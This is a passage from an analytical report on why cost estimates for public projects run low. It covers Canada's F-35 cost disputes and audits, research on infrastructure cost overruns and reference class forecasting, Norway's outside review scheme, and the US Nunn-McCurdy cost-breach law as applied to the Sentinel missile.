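Page's office extended National Defence's support costs to 30 years to match the period of its own estimate. This brought the department's total to US$17.6 billion, which was US$11.7 billion below the office's. Nearly half of the gap was in operating and support costs, where the office had unknowingly compared its full estimate with the department's contracted support alone.

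Ferguson's audit showed that National Defence was using an internal estimate of $25.1 billion while it disputed Page's work. Page's 20-year estimate was lower, at US$22.6 billion, as CP24 reported. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover somewhat different items, and the department's included future inflation while Page's used 2009 prices.

National Defence and the Parliamentary Budget Officer genuinely disagreed about the price of the aircraft. The officer's *Comparing PBO and DND Cost Estimates on Canada's Proposed Acquisition* (2011) gives the department's figure as US$75 million each and the officer's as about US$128 million. The department relied partly on cost data from the American programme. The budget office used the history of fighter aircraft, whose cost per kilogram, adjusted for inflation, had risen from under US$1,000 in 1950 to about US$10,000. It applied that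 trend to the F-35's weight to estimate an average for the whole production run. It then raised the figure to US$148.5 million for Canada, which planned to buy early, before manufacturers had learned to build the aircraft more cheaply.

This produced US$9.7 billion for the 65 aircraft, against the department's $6.0 billion. The figures probably differed partly because the department's price covered the airframe, systems and engine, while Page's also included fixed production costs. To support his figure, he cited an American audit's US$133 million, but that was an average across all three versions of the F-35. His office admitted that a method based on past fighters would fail if the F-35 broke the trend.

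Operating costs were disputed too. National Defence had assumed that an F-35 would cost the same to maintain as a CF-18. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Life-Cycle Cost of F-35 Fleet Could Reach $126 Billion* rejected that assumption and added other costs and risks to reach the total in its title. No air force had yet flown the F-35 long enough to settle the question from experience.

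### How far Canada was committed by 2010

Canada had not signed a contract to buy the F-35 when it announced the purchase, and Page's office told MPs that withdrawing would cost nothing extra. Ferguson thought the decision had in effect been made four years earlier.

National Defence joined the American-led development programme in 1997. In December 2006 it signed an agreement for the production phase, which brought Canada's total commitment to about US$710 million. Officials told ministers, correctly, that the agreement did not oblige Canada to buy the aircraft. Ferguson saw no evidence that they also told them Canadian companies would keep their work on the programme only if Canada bought the F-35. By 2009 the department was warning that delay could cost those companies billions of dollars in contracts.

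Public Works, the buying department, checked the purchase very late. The department first received a copy of the 2006 agreement in December 2009. On 1 June 2010 it offered to accept a purchase without competition if National Defence confirmed in a letter that it needed a "fifth generation" fighter and that only the F-35 qualified. "Fifth generation" is a manufacturers' term with no agreed definition. National Defence sent the letter the same day, with no supporting documents. Officials in both departments had already signed the decision papers.

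Information about risk also did not reach the minister. Canadian officials sat on the programme's senior committees and heard regularly about its delays and rising costs. In February 2010 the Pentagon formally notified National Defence that development would take longer and cost more than planned. Ferguson found no mention of these problems in the minister's briefing materials. Before the July announcement, a review board rated the risk "medium", lower than in 2008.

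Both departments accepted the facts in the audit but rejected Ferguson's conclusion that they had not shown due diligence.

### The reforms after 2012

The government set up a secretariat to oversee the purchase and promised Parliament yearly cost updates. KPMG's framework required estimates of the full life-cycle cost, and outside reviewers checked them. National Defence's *Annual Update* (2014) shows that a different firm, Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, later reviewed the estimates under the same framework.

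The framework set out principles and left some choices to National Defence, so there are two totals for the full period. The department excluded replacement aircraft from its main figure because a later government could decide whether to buy them. It also conceded that its $602 million purchase contingency, under 7 per cent of the purchase cost, might be low for a project of this size.

Cost estimates should become firmer as a project advances. While National Defence is still comparing options, its figures are indicative and rest on broad assumptions. It produces what it calls a substantive estimate only after planning the work in detail.

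The F-35 announcement came before this sequence was complete. In March 2011 National Defence told Page's office that detailed analysis of the whole project was still to come, in a phase due to last until autumn 2012. The department had set the $9 billion budget in 2008 and treated it as a ceiling, though Ferguson found no documented analysis behind it. If the aircraft's price rises under a fixed ceiling, the department must buy fewer aircraft, cut flying hours or ask for more money later.

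The 2012 figures led the government to put the purchase aside and look at other options. It then chose the F-35 again, this time through a competition. The CF-18s had to keep flying in the meantime. Ferguson reported in 2012 that they would reach the end of their service lives between 2017 and 2020, and Canada now plans to retire the last of them in 2032.

### The 2025 audit

In December 2022, Canada finalised an arrangement with the United States for 88 aircraft (Hogan, *Opening Statement before the Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2025). Karen Hogan, the current auditor general, examined the purchase in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Delivering Canada's Future Fighter Jet Capability* (2025).

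In 2022, National Defence projected a cost of $19 billion. By 2024, its projection had risen 46 per cent to $27.7 billion. *Canada's F-35 purchase plagued by cost increases and delays* (Lévesque, 2025) reports that the department needed another $5.5 billion for infrastructure and weapons to make the fleet fully operational, an amount Hogan treated as a minimum. Including it brings the total to $33.2 billion, 75 per cent above the 2022 figure. Reports that the cost had nearly doubled therefore overstated the increase, with or without the additional $5.5 billion.

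The $27.7 billion isn't comparable to the $25.8 billion of 2012, although the amounts are close. The newer figure covers acquiring 88 aircraft with their equipment, weapons, facilities and training, but not decades of flying them. The $5.5 billion gap is more like the omissions that Ferguson criticised, because the air force will have to pay for any weapons and buildings it needs to use its fighters fully.

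The Canadian Press' *Auditor general finds F-35 costs soared due to project delays, pilot shortages* (2025) gives Hogan's reasons in its title. A pilot shortage better explains why the fleet is late than why it is expensive. National Defence's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for answering MPs' questions, attributes most of the cost increase to the pandemic's effects on supply chains, labour, inflation and exchange rates.

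The department could not control those things. But it made the $19 billion projection in 2022, when the pandemic was in its third year and prices were already rising quickly. It could have allowed for some of the increase, or published a range that included it.

### The order in late 2026

Prime Minister Mark Carney put the order under review in March 2025, three months before Hogan reported. CityNews' *Canada poised to join next-gen jet fighter program as an observer* (2026) attributes the review to the trade war with the United States. El Destape's *Canadá sigue estudiando plan para adquirir aviones de combate de EEUU*, a Reuters story in Spanish, adds that Carney thought Canada relied too much on the American defence industry. The review should have finished in about September 2025.

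The review was still open on 29 October 2026, days after the air force received its first two F-35s at a base in Arizona. The defence minister, David McGuinty, said the government would take all the time it needed and was considering industrial benefits and new autonomous aircraft, among other things, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the new cost figures started the review or changed a decision.

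Canada has committed money to at least the first 16 aircraft and has ordered spare parts. Two secondhand reports, Dnes.bg's *Военни разходи* and Báo Mới's *Canada cân nhắc thay 72 chiếc F-35A bằng tiêm kích Thụy Điển*, say that it has also paid for some of the parts that manufacturers need years in advance to build the next 14. If so, Canada could still stop at 16 but would waste some money.

Ministers therefore still have to decide about the other 72. Hogan's total of $27.7 billion isn't enough to base that decision on, because it covers all 88 aircraft and includes money that Canada can no longer save. Ministers need the remaining cost of the F-35s and the cost of the main alternative, a mixed fleet of F-35s and Swedish Gripens. The Gripens would require their own training, maintenance and spare parts.

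Work on the bases is going ahead during the review. The government has approved $7.3 billion for a separate fighter infrastructure project, whose costs are not yet final, according to its November 2026 answer to an MP. The answer is cited in *First F-35 won't reach Cold Lake until late 2028* (Gunn Reid, 2026), a report for the partisan outlet Rebel News. It is unclear how much of the $7.3 billion overlaps with the $5.5 billion in Hogan's audit.

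## Why early estimates are low: evidence from transport projects

Auditors traced Canada's low figures for helicopters and fighters to specific omissions. But low early estimates are normal for large projects, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why. Some blame optimism, others lying. Still others point out that approving bodies tend to pick the proposals with the lowest estimates, so costs would overrun even if every estimator were honest and competent. The cause matters because a disclosure rule can only make applicants reveal what they know.

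### The 258 projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the estimated and final construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The projects, finished between 1927 and 1998, cost about US$90 billion in total, in 1995 prices.

The researchers measured overruns against the budget at the "decision to build", when a parliament, ministry or board approved the project. They adjusted the figures for inflation. If they had no estimate from that moment, they used the closest available, which was usually later and tended to make the overrun look smaller.

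Costs ran over in 86 per cent of the projects. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the overruns spread around their average.

| Project type | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 30 points |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 points |

The sample was not random. The researchers found cost data for 343 projects and rejected 85 whose data they could not use. They suspected that the remaining projects were better run than most, because managers have little reason to publish an embarrassing overrun. The true average overrun may therefore be higher. They had too little data on private projects to tell whether companies estimate costs more accurately than governments.

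Estimates had not improved over the 70 years either, as far as the researchers could tell.

### The case for deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that if estimators were making honest mistakes, for lack of data or good methods, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the errors would average out near zero. They also expected accuracy to improve with practice. In the data, the errors did not average out near zero, and accuracy did not improve.

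Optimism better explains why the estimates err on the low side. An optimistic engineer expects firm ground and prompt permits, and believes the low figure she submits. The researchers rejected optimism as a main cause because they thought a whole profession was unlikely to keep fooling itself for 70 years. That argument is weak because people learn from mistakes only if they find out about them, and an estimator may have changed jobs long before the railway opens. Flyvbjerg later gave psychology a much larger role. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) treats psychological and political bias together as the root cause, and describes delusion and deception as complementary.

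In 2002 the researchers attributed low estimates to money and politics. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and engineers, builders and local politicians gain if it goes ahead. The best evidence came from Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher, who interviewed people involved in planning US public transport. They told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner repeatedly lowered the costs and raised the passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts.

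Such interviews show that some planners understate costs on purpose, but not how many do. In their abstract, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl call lying the best explanation for low estimates, but in the article they say they have not conclusively proved that it is the main cause.

A project with an understated cost can displace a better one whose sponsors gave an honest figure. Some planners still defended low figures as a way to save public money, arguing that contractors spend whatever the budget allows.

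Investors can also receive a best case presented as a forecast. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987 to pay for the Channel tunnel, it said in its prospectus that 10 per cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Only a project with no delays, design changes or geological trouble could have met that forecast. The World Bank calls this way of forecasting the "everything goes according to plan" principle.

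### How honest estimates produce overruns

Honest errors need not average out among the projects that get built, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed.

Suppose six towns each want a bridge. Every bridge would really cost 100, and all six would be equally useful. The towns' engineers are honest but imprecise, and they estimate 80, 90, 100, 100, 110 and 120. Their estimates average 100, the true cost. The government can afford two bridges and picks the two with the lowest estimates. It budgets 170 but pays 200, an overrun of 18 per cent.

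The bridges estimated at 110 and 120 would have come in under budget, but the government doesn't build them, so nobody finds out. If it had built all six, it would have budgeted 600 and paid 600. If it had built only the bridge with the lowest estimate, the overrun would have been 25 per cent. Stricter selection therefore increases the overrun. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

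In the general model, each project has a true payoff X, but the approving body sees only a forecast, Y. The forecasts are right on average, so the mean of Y − X across all candidates is zero. A project goes ahead if Y, after some random influences on the decision, clears a threshold c. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the mean of Y − X among approved projects is above zero and grows as c rises. This holds even when the forecast doesn't settle the decision, as long as a higher forecast improves a project's chances. They also prove that choosing by forecast beats choosing at random if projects with higher payoffs tend to get higher forecasts, so rough estimates are still useful.

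To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and had a computer pick the 100 proposals that then looked best. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced an average overrun of about 15 per cent. A standard deviation of 50 per cent produced an average overrun of about 30 per cent, slightly more than the 2002 average, even though the simulation included no optimism or lying.

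Nobody knows whether real errors are that large. As a rough guide, overruns on roads had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The simulated overrun of 15 per cent would account for most of the 20 per cent average on roads. Rail overruns are harder to explain this way. In another simulation, with errors of 40 per cent, the overrun came close to 40 per cent only when nine in ten proposals were rejected. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument, but concede that they have not refuted his conclusion.

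Optimism, deliberate understatement and selection lead to different predictions. Optimists should underestimate the cost of rejected projects as well as approved ones, and should tell their colleagues the same figure they submit. If applicants understate costs on purpose, someone in their office should have a higher figure. If selection alone explains the low estimates, the estimates for all candidates should be right on average, and the rejected projects would have cost less than their estimates. Nobody can check the estimates for rejected projects, because those projects were never built.

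Some evidence fits more than one explanation. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suggested that roads overrun less than railways because American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail promoters more often have to win votes or grants and so have more reason to understate costs. But competition also strengthens selection. An auditor who can read the applicant's files is better placed than a statistician to distinguish understatement from selection. Fraser, for example, found that National Defence already planned to modify the Chinook.

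### The dispute over the baseline

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, harshly criticized the 2002 study. They called "error or lie" a false choice and attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes in scope (what the project includes). They wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contract signing, because measuring from the decision to build could inflate them.

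Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. A builder can be judged against the contract, but judging whether ministers knew what they were approving requires the estimate they had at the time. That estimate is surely the right baseline for a study of disclosure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues added that the real decision often comes well before the formal one, and that overruns measured from that point are typically larger still.

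On scope, they answered that planners know projects grow but repeatedly underestimate by how much. This answer is convincing for predictable additions, such as the fences and safer crossings that Los Angeles added to its Blue Line railway, but less so when the approving body later asks for something new.

The critics also cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had reported that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that the institute had assumed no early overruns for the 68 per cent of projects without early data, and had dropped 56 extreme cases. They added that Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95 per cent of them, even when measured from the contract.

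They were less persuasive on causes. They repeated that honest errors would be close to random, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown that this need not be true of approved projects. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the cost and difficulty of their own plans, came from flawed methods. Andalib and Mills (2026), in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, still describe the problem as unresolved.

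Newer Swedish data show how much the measured overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024; journal version 2025) tracked projects through four successive national transport plans. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 per cent on average between a project's first appearance in a plan and its being ready to build. Later increases were much smaller, with the final cost of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 averaging 4 per cent above the estimate at the formal go-ahead.

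The Swedish government has nearly always committed to a project before it makes the formal final decision, which is based on good information. Projects pass through three approval stages, but when officials revise the plan every four years, they usually propose dropping very few projects, and often none. The first estimate therefore matters most, and planners often make it before they have soil data.

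Eliasson calls this lock-in and thinks it does more harm than the overruns. If decision-makers had known the true costs, they might have spent the money on other projects or cheaper designs. Lock-in also raises costs, because a municipality whose cooperation the project needs can demand extras once nobody is willing to cancel.

Eliasson sees no reason for the Swedish Transport Administration to understate costs, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects, though outside promoters may have one. He works for the administration as well as for Linköping University, so he is not neutral on this point.

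His figures also suggest a more ordinary explanation. The most common change in cost before construction was close to zero, but a minority of projects became far more expensive and pulled up the average. Estimates of the most likely cost will therefore be too low on average. If a tunnel has a 90 per cent chance of costing 100 and a 10 per cent chance of costing 400, its most likely cost is 100 but its average cost is 130.

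### Reference class forecasting

An approving body can correct a low estimate without knowing why it is low. In reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg recommends and Britain's Department for Transport uses, an analyst looks at how similar projects turned out instead of studying the new one in more detail. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a group of finished projects of the same kind, called the reference class.
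2. For each one, calculate the overrun from the estimate at the same decision point, and rank the overruns from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what chance of staying within budget is acceptable. Find the overrun that this share of past projects did not exceed, and add that percentage to the new estimate.

Suppose a railway is estimated to cost £2 billion and an analyst wants an 85 per cent chance of staying within budget. With the full list of 58 rail overruns, the analyst would raise the estimate by the 50th lowest. The average and standard deviation are enough to approximate that overrun if the overruns follow a bell curve.

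Half of a bell curve lies below its average, so adding the average of 44.7 per cent gives a budget of £2.9 billion that the railway has an even chance of meeting. Planners call this the P50. A P85 budget has an 85 per cent chance of being enough. About 85 per cent of the curve lies below a point 1.04 standard deviations above the average, so the increase for a P85 budget is 44.7 + (1.04 × 38), or about 84 per cent, which gives £3.7 billion.

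Real overruns have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the exact figures would differ somewhat, but the choice of project class can matter more. The same £2 billion scheme would have a P85 of about £4.0 billion if the analyst classed it as a bridge or tunnel, and about £3.0 billion if the analyst classed it as a road. An applicant who dislikes the result therefore has a reason to dispute the class.

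For some kinds of project, even a well-chosen reference class is of limited help. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared information technology with 22 other project types and found that it carried the greatest cost risk. The distribution they fitted to IT overruns has an infinite mean, so the average overrun does not converge as more projects finish, because another extreme overrun can always shift it. An analyst can still calculate a P85, but it does not show how large the overruns in the remaining 15 per cent might be.

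Eliasson cites research that found smaller overruns in Britain after officials adopted the method. That is encouraging, but a bigger budget is also easier to stay within. Promoters who expect officials to add 45 per cent can also submit a lower estimate.

Reference class forecasting also does little to change which projects are selected. If the government added 18 per cent to all six bridge estimates, it would correctly budget about 200 for its two bridges, but it would still pick the same two. The method affects the choice only between projects in different classes, for instance by raising rail estimates more than road estimates.

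### What disclosure can fix

A disclosure rule is most effective against deliberate understatement, because the applicant already has a higher estimate to disclose. The approving body can demand internal estimates and earlier drafts, and penalise applicants who leave them out. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl went further in 2002 and proposed financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. Under the selection model, however, approved projects will overrun on average even if every applicant is honest, so it would be fairer to punish concealment than overruns.

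Optimistic estimators have no higher private estimate to disclose, so the approving body needs information from elsewhere, such as the record of past projects or an outside review of the estimate. If estimators give the most likely cost, asking them for a range and an average as well may be enough.

Selection is the hardest case for a disclosure rule because no one has concealed anything. The government in the bridge example could have every engineer's notes and still budget 170 for two bridges that cost 200. If it also knew how many proposals had competed and how inaccurate estimates at that stage usually are, it could expect the chosen projects to cost more than estimated. To choose better projects, though, it has to keep several candidates past the first approval stage, pay for better estimates and drop the projects that then look poor. Eliasson recommends this, while acknowledging that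 it is slow and expensive and that politicians hate to cancel projects they have promised.

He also argues that the cause of a low estimate matters little, because the remedy is always to reconsider the project. But an approving body that wants honest figures next time needs to know whether someone hid a cost or nobody foresaw it.

### The hiding hand

The development economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because planners also underestimate their ability to solve them. They start projects they might otherwise have rejected, then find solutions they had not planned when difficulties arise. He called this the hiding hand. If he was right, full disclosure would stop some good projects.

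The hypothetical project described earlier has an expected benefit of 100 and a true cost of 140, so an approving body that knew the cost would refuse it. But if the builders run into difficulty and then find new uses for what they are building, the benefit could rise to 180. The project would then have a net gain of 40, which an honest cost estimate would have prevented.

The weight this deserves depends on how often it happens. Suppose that in the unhappy version the project costs 140 and brings a benefit of only 70, for a loss of 70. If disclosure would stop both versions, it does more good than harm as long as the happy version makes up less than about 64 per cent of cases.

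Hirschman studied 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used a much larger sample in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) and found his pattern to be rare. They more often found what they call the malevolent hiding hand, in which planners foresee neither the high costs nor the low benefits. Flyvbjerg also published a test of his own, based on 2,062 projects.

Selection alone could produce this double disappointment, so the result is not good evidence about planners' psychology, but it is still evidence against relying on ignorance to produce good projects. The data cover only projects that somebody started, so they omit any that would have turned out well but were stopped by a frank estimate.

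Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika published critical comments on Flyvbjerg's test. In his response, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg agreed with them that the hiding hand exists, since benefits sometimes exceed the forecast by more than costs do, but he rejected Hirschman's claim that it is typical.

The exchange also touched on wider development effects, which may give Hirschman's side a stronger argument. A dam or railway project can train workers and attract industries that were not in any forecast. Comparing forecast and actual benefits may leave out these effects, as well as unplanned harm.

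Even if Hirschman was right, he was writing about planners who did not know how difficult their projects would be, while a disclosure rule covers what applicants already know. His argument could justify the 2006 Chinook submission only if ministers who knew about the planned modifications would have been too timid to approve a good helicopter.

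## Two rules that force disclosure: Norway's outside review and the US cost-breach law

Norway makes large state projects pass two outside reviews before parliament sets their budgets. The US rule applies later, when the cost of a major weapons programme grows by more than a set percentage. The Department of Defense must then tell Congress, and if the growth is large enough, it must either justify the programme or end it. Neither rule requires proof that anyone hid a cost, which is an advantage because estimates for approved projects tend to be too low even when they are honest.

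### Norway's two reviews

Norway began outside reviews in 2000, after what the timeline in *Concept State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025) calls a wave of cost overruns. At first consultants checked only the cost estimate and management plan, just before a project went to parliament, and only for projects above 500 million kroner. In 2005 the government added an earlier review of the choice of concept, meaning the kind of solution the state will pursue, such as a bridge or a better ferry. The reason, according to NTNU's *Background and history*, was that this choice is the most important one the state makes as a project's owner. (NTNU is the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, whose Concept programme studies the scheme.)

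The current rules, set out in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), apply to state projects with an estimated budget above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. The threshold applies to the high P85 estimate of the whole investment, whoever pays for it, so a ministry can't get under it by funding part of the project with tolls or loans.

In the first review, called QA1, the ministry must compare doing nothing with at least two different kinds of solution. It gives a cost–benefit analysis for each, with P50 and P85 estimates of the investment cost. Consultants check this work, and the cabinet then chooses a solution or drops the project. The responsible agency designs the chosen solution in detail and estimates its cost again. Consultants check that estimate in the second review, QA2, before the government asks the Storting, Norway's parliament,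 for the money.

The consultants come from seven groups of firms that hold a framework agreement with the Ministry of Finance. The Ministry of Finance and the ministry sponsoring the project commission each review together, so the sponsor doesn't hire the consultants alone. The sponsor does decide when the project is ready for review.

The estimates must include everything the project needs to perform its intended function, including staff training. A defence ministry that already wanted bigger fuel tanks on a helicopter would have to price them at the first gate. After choosing a concept, the agency keeps a log of each change, the reason for it and who decided it. If the scope, cost or benefits have changed significantly by the end of the design work, the agency has to reconsider whether the concept is suitable.

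The rules leave some gaps. State oil investments, hospitals and the national grid company are outside the scheme, and the state's road and railway companies arrange their own version of the second review. A ministry can skip QA1 if it persuades the Ministry of Finance that there are fewer than two real alternatives. Parliament's budget covers investment only, so the cost–benefit analysis has to account for the decades of operation. The required contents of the management plan include no heading for the cost of cancelling the project, which can determine whether a later gate is worth having.

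### How the agency gets from a cost estimate to two budgets

The agency starts with the base cost, which covers the known work plus an uplift for details it has yet to specify, but includes no allowance for risk. It then lists two kinds of uncertainty. Estimate uncertainty is how far each price or quantity could differ from its entry in the estimate. Event uncertainty covers things that may or may not happen, each with a probability. Combining both with the base cost gives a range of possible final costs and the chance of each.

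Suppose a road has a base cost of 1,000 million kroner. Deeper foundations would add 50 million, higher steel prices 100 million and a stronger tunnel lining 200 million. Each of these has a 50 per cent chance of happening. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the contractor hits crushed rock, which would add 400 million. The four risks are independent.

If the rock is sound, the final cost is one of eight figures from 1,000 to 1,350, in steps of 50, each with an overall chance of 10 per cent. If the rock is bad, it is one of eight figures from 1,400 to 1,750, also in steps of 50, each with an overall chance of 2.5 per cent. The chance that a budget will be enough is the sum of the chances of every cost up to and including that budget.

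| Budget (million kroner) | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the base cost) | 10% |
| 1,200 (P50) | 50% |
| 1,350 | 80% |
| 1,450 (P85) | 85% |
| 1,750 | 100% |

Real analyses have many more items and a continuous range for most of them, but the logic is the same. If the agency forgot about the rock, it would calculate a P50 of 1,150 and a P85 of 1,300. The P50 would be only slightly low, but the supposed P85 would have a 70 per cent chance of being enough. Leaving out an event distorts the top of the range most. Outside reviewers can be most useful in catching these omissions, because someone who has seen other tunnels is more likely to notice one than someone who rechecks the steel prices.

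Norway normally gives the agency the P50 as its target, and parliament approves a ceiling based on the P85. The ceiling is a little lower than the P85 because the agency must draw up a reduction list, a ranked set of cuts it could make if costs rose. If the road's list included a rest area and a cycle path worth 50 million, parliament would approve 1,400 million.

Each figure suits the body that uses it. If parliament approved only the P50, half of all projects would have to return for more money, whereas about one in seven should at the P85.

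### Does a disclosed contingency get spent?

One objection to disclosure is that an agency will spend a reserve it knows about. Because the money is there, its managers can settle a contractor's claim with little resistance or add a nicer junction. Some of the planners in the transport research defended low estimates for this reason. If they are right, an approving body raises the cost of a project by asking to see the contingency.

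In the road example, the cost averages 1,255 million if nobody wastes anything. If the agency always spends its full budget, the waste depends on the size of that budget, even when Parliament has seen the same P85. With a budget of 1,450 million, the average cost rises to about 1,476 million, of which 221 million is waste. With a budget of 1,200 million, and extra money only for real need, the average is 1,305 million, of which 50 million is waste.

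Governments can answer the objection by showing the reserve to the approving body without handing it to the people who spend the money. Norway calls the gap between the two budgets the uncertainty provision. For projects that need their own allocation, the government must say who may decide to use it. Roads, railways and military projects are mostly paid for from an existing budget line, and any use of the provision must fit within that line. An agency that draws on it has less for its other projects, which probably restrains spending better than requiring a signature would.

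The split works only if someone outside the agency controls the release and is willing to refuse. It also doesn't stop an agency from padding its estimate before the ministry divides the money, and there is evidence that Norwegian agencies did this.

### What the reviews achieved

In an early evaluation based mostly on the second review, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reported that 80 per cent of projects stayed within the budget that parliament had approved. If the ceilings were true P85s, about 85 per cent should have done so. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size among 40 projects, but among several hundred it would suggest that the ceilings were slightly low. The 20 per cent that ran over is still far below the 86 per cent of transport projects that did so in the international study of 2002. Part of the difference arises because that study measured against single estimates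 with no P85 margin, which are easier to exceed.

Overestimates may also account for part of the improvement. In *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that outside review had reduced overruns on Norwegian roads. But the road authorities' own estimates had become systematically too high instead of more accurate. The consultants' estimates were closer to the final cost.

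Odeck and colleagues still judged the scheme a success and suggested extending it to smaller projects, where overruns had been very large. That seems fair as a judgment on overruns, but an estimate that is too high can also lead to a bad decision. If the agency puts the cost of a road at 120 when it would really cost 100 and bring benefits of 110, the road looks like a loss. Nobody will build it, so nobody will record the mistake. The consultants' better accuracy is therefore the most important part of the scheme, and it helps only if ministers use the consultants' figure.

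The larger weakness is that overruns measured from parliament's vote leave out any change in the estimate before the vote. Welde and Odeck (2017), in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, found that estimates for Norwegian road projects increased substantially in that earlier period, even among projects whose later overruns were small. A conference abstract by Welde, Odeck and Saxebol reports that estimates rose by 30 to 50 per cent on average during early planning, while the average overrun during construction was negligible.

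A road that entered planning at 1,000 million kroner would therefore have reached parliament at 1,300 to 1,500 million and then stayed on budget. By then the alternatives were no longer being considered, the same lock-in that Eliasson found in Sweden. Welde and colleagues concluded that reviewers should focus on the early estimates, which often determine whether a project goes ahead.

The government has since tried to do that. The presentation *Norwegian state project model* describes rising costs in early planning as a past problem and lists the remedies introduced in 2017. The cabinet sets a P50 target when it chooses the concept, the agency records changes against that target, and large changes go back to the cabinet. A 40 per cent increase can still happen under these rules, but it should become visible before it is too late for ministers to choose another option.

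Much of this research comes from people close to the scheme. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold's *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* discloses that Welde works for the Concept programme, which the Ministry of Finance pays for. The findings about padded estimates and early growth are unflattering to the ministry, which is some reason to trust them.

### The US cost-breach law

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982 so that it could see when major weapons were getting more expensive. The law applies to the Pentagon's largest programmes, which in 2020 prices means those expected to spend more than about $3.1 billion on procurement or $525 million on research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). (The service does research for members of Congress.)

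The law tracks unit cost, which the service's earlier report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines in two ways. One is the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units bought. The other counts only procurement cost. A programme is in breach if either figure rises too far above its baseline estimate.

| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
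|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

The second column is there because the department can revise a programme's baseline, and repeated revisions may keep the programme from ever showing a large cost overrun. GAO told Congress in 2011 that reported breaches rose in 2005 and 2006, when Congress made the department also measure costs against the original baseline.

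Unit cost is an awkward measure when the department changes how many units it orders. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. At 100 missiles, the unit cost is $200 million. If the department cuts the order to 50, the unit cost rises by 50 per cent to $300 million, a critical breach, although the total falls from $20 billion to $15 billion. Such cuts caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021. The department must still notify Congress, which then has to work out whether anything went wrong.

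After a breach, the following happens:

1. The military service's acquisition chief confirms the breach, and the department notifies Congress, normally within 45 days of the end of the quarter.
2. If the breach is critical, the department looks for the root cause and makes a new cost estimate.
3. The department either certifies to Congress that the programme should continue or terminates it. The Congressional Research Service gives the deadline as 60 days.
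4. If the programme continues, the department withdraws its latest milestone approval and restructures it. The programme then has to pass that gate again.

Termination has been the default since a 2009 reform. To avoid it, the department must certify that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements, that the new estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to it, and that its managers can control its cost.

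These conditions are strict as written, but the department itself judges whether they are met. The second condition also takes the requirements as given, so a cheaper weapon that did nine tenths of the job would fail the test, even if Congress might have preferred it.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos across the northern plains. The Air Force started the programme in 2016. In September 2020, Sentinel passed Milestone B, the gate at which a weapon enters full development, and the Air Force awarded Northrop Grumman a $13.3 billion contract to build it.

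The purchase includes more than the missile. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) explains that all of the Minuteman system's facilities, more than 600 in five states, need replacing. The 2020 plan relied on converting the old silos and reusing most of the cable routes.

On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. According to Knox (2024), *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up*, the Air Force reported a cost increase of at least 37 per cent. William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, certified the programme on 8 July, nearly six months later. The Department of Defense then put the cost at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate, which implies an earlier figure of about $78 billion. Both figures are in 2020 dollars, so inflation since then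 doesn't explain the gap.

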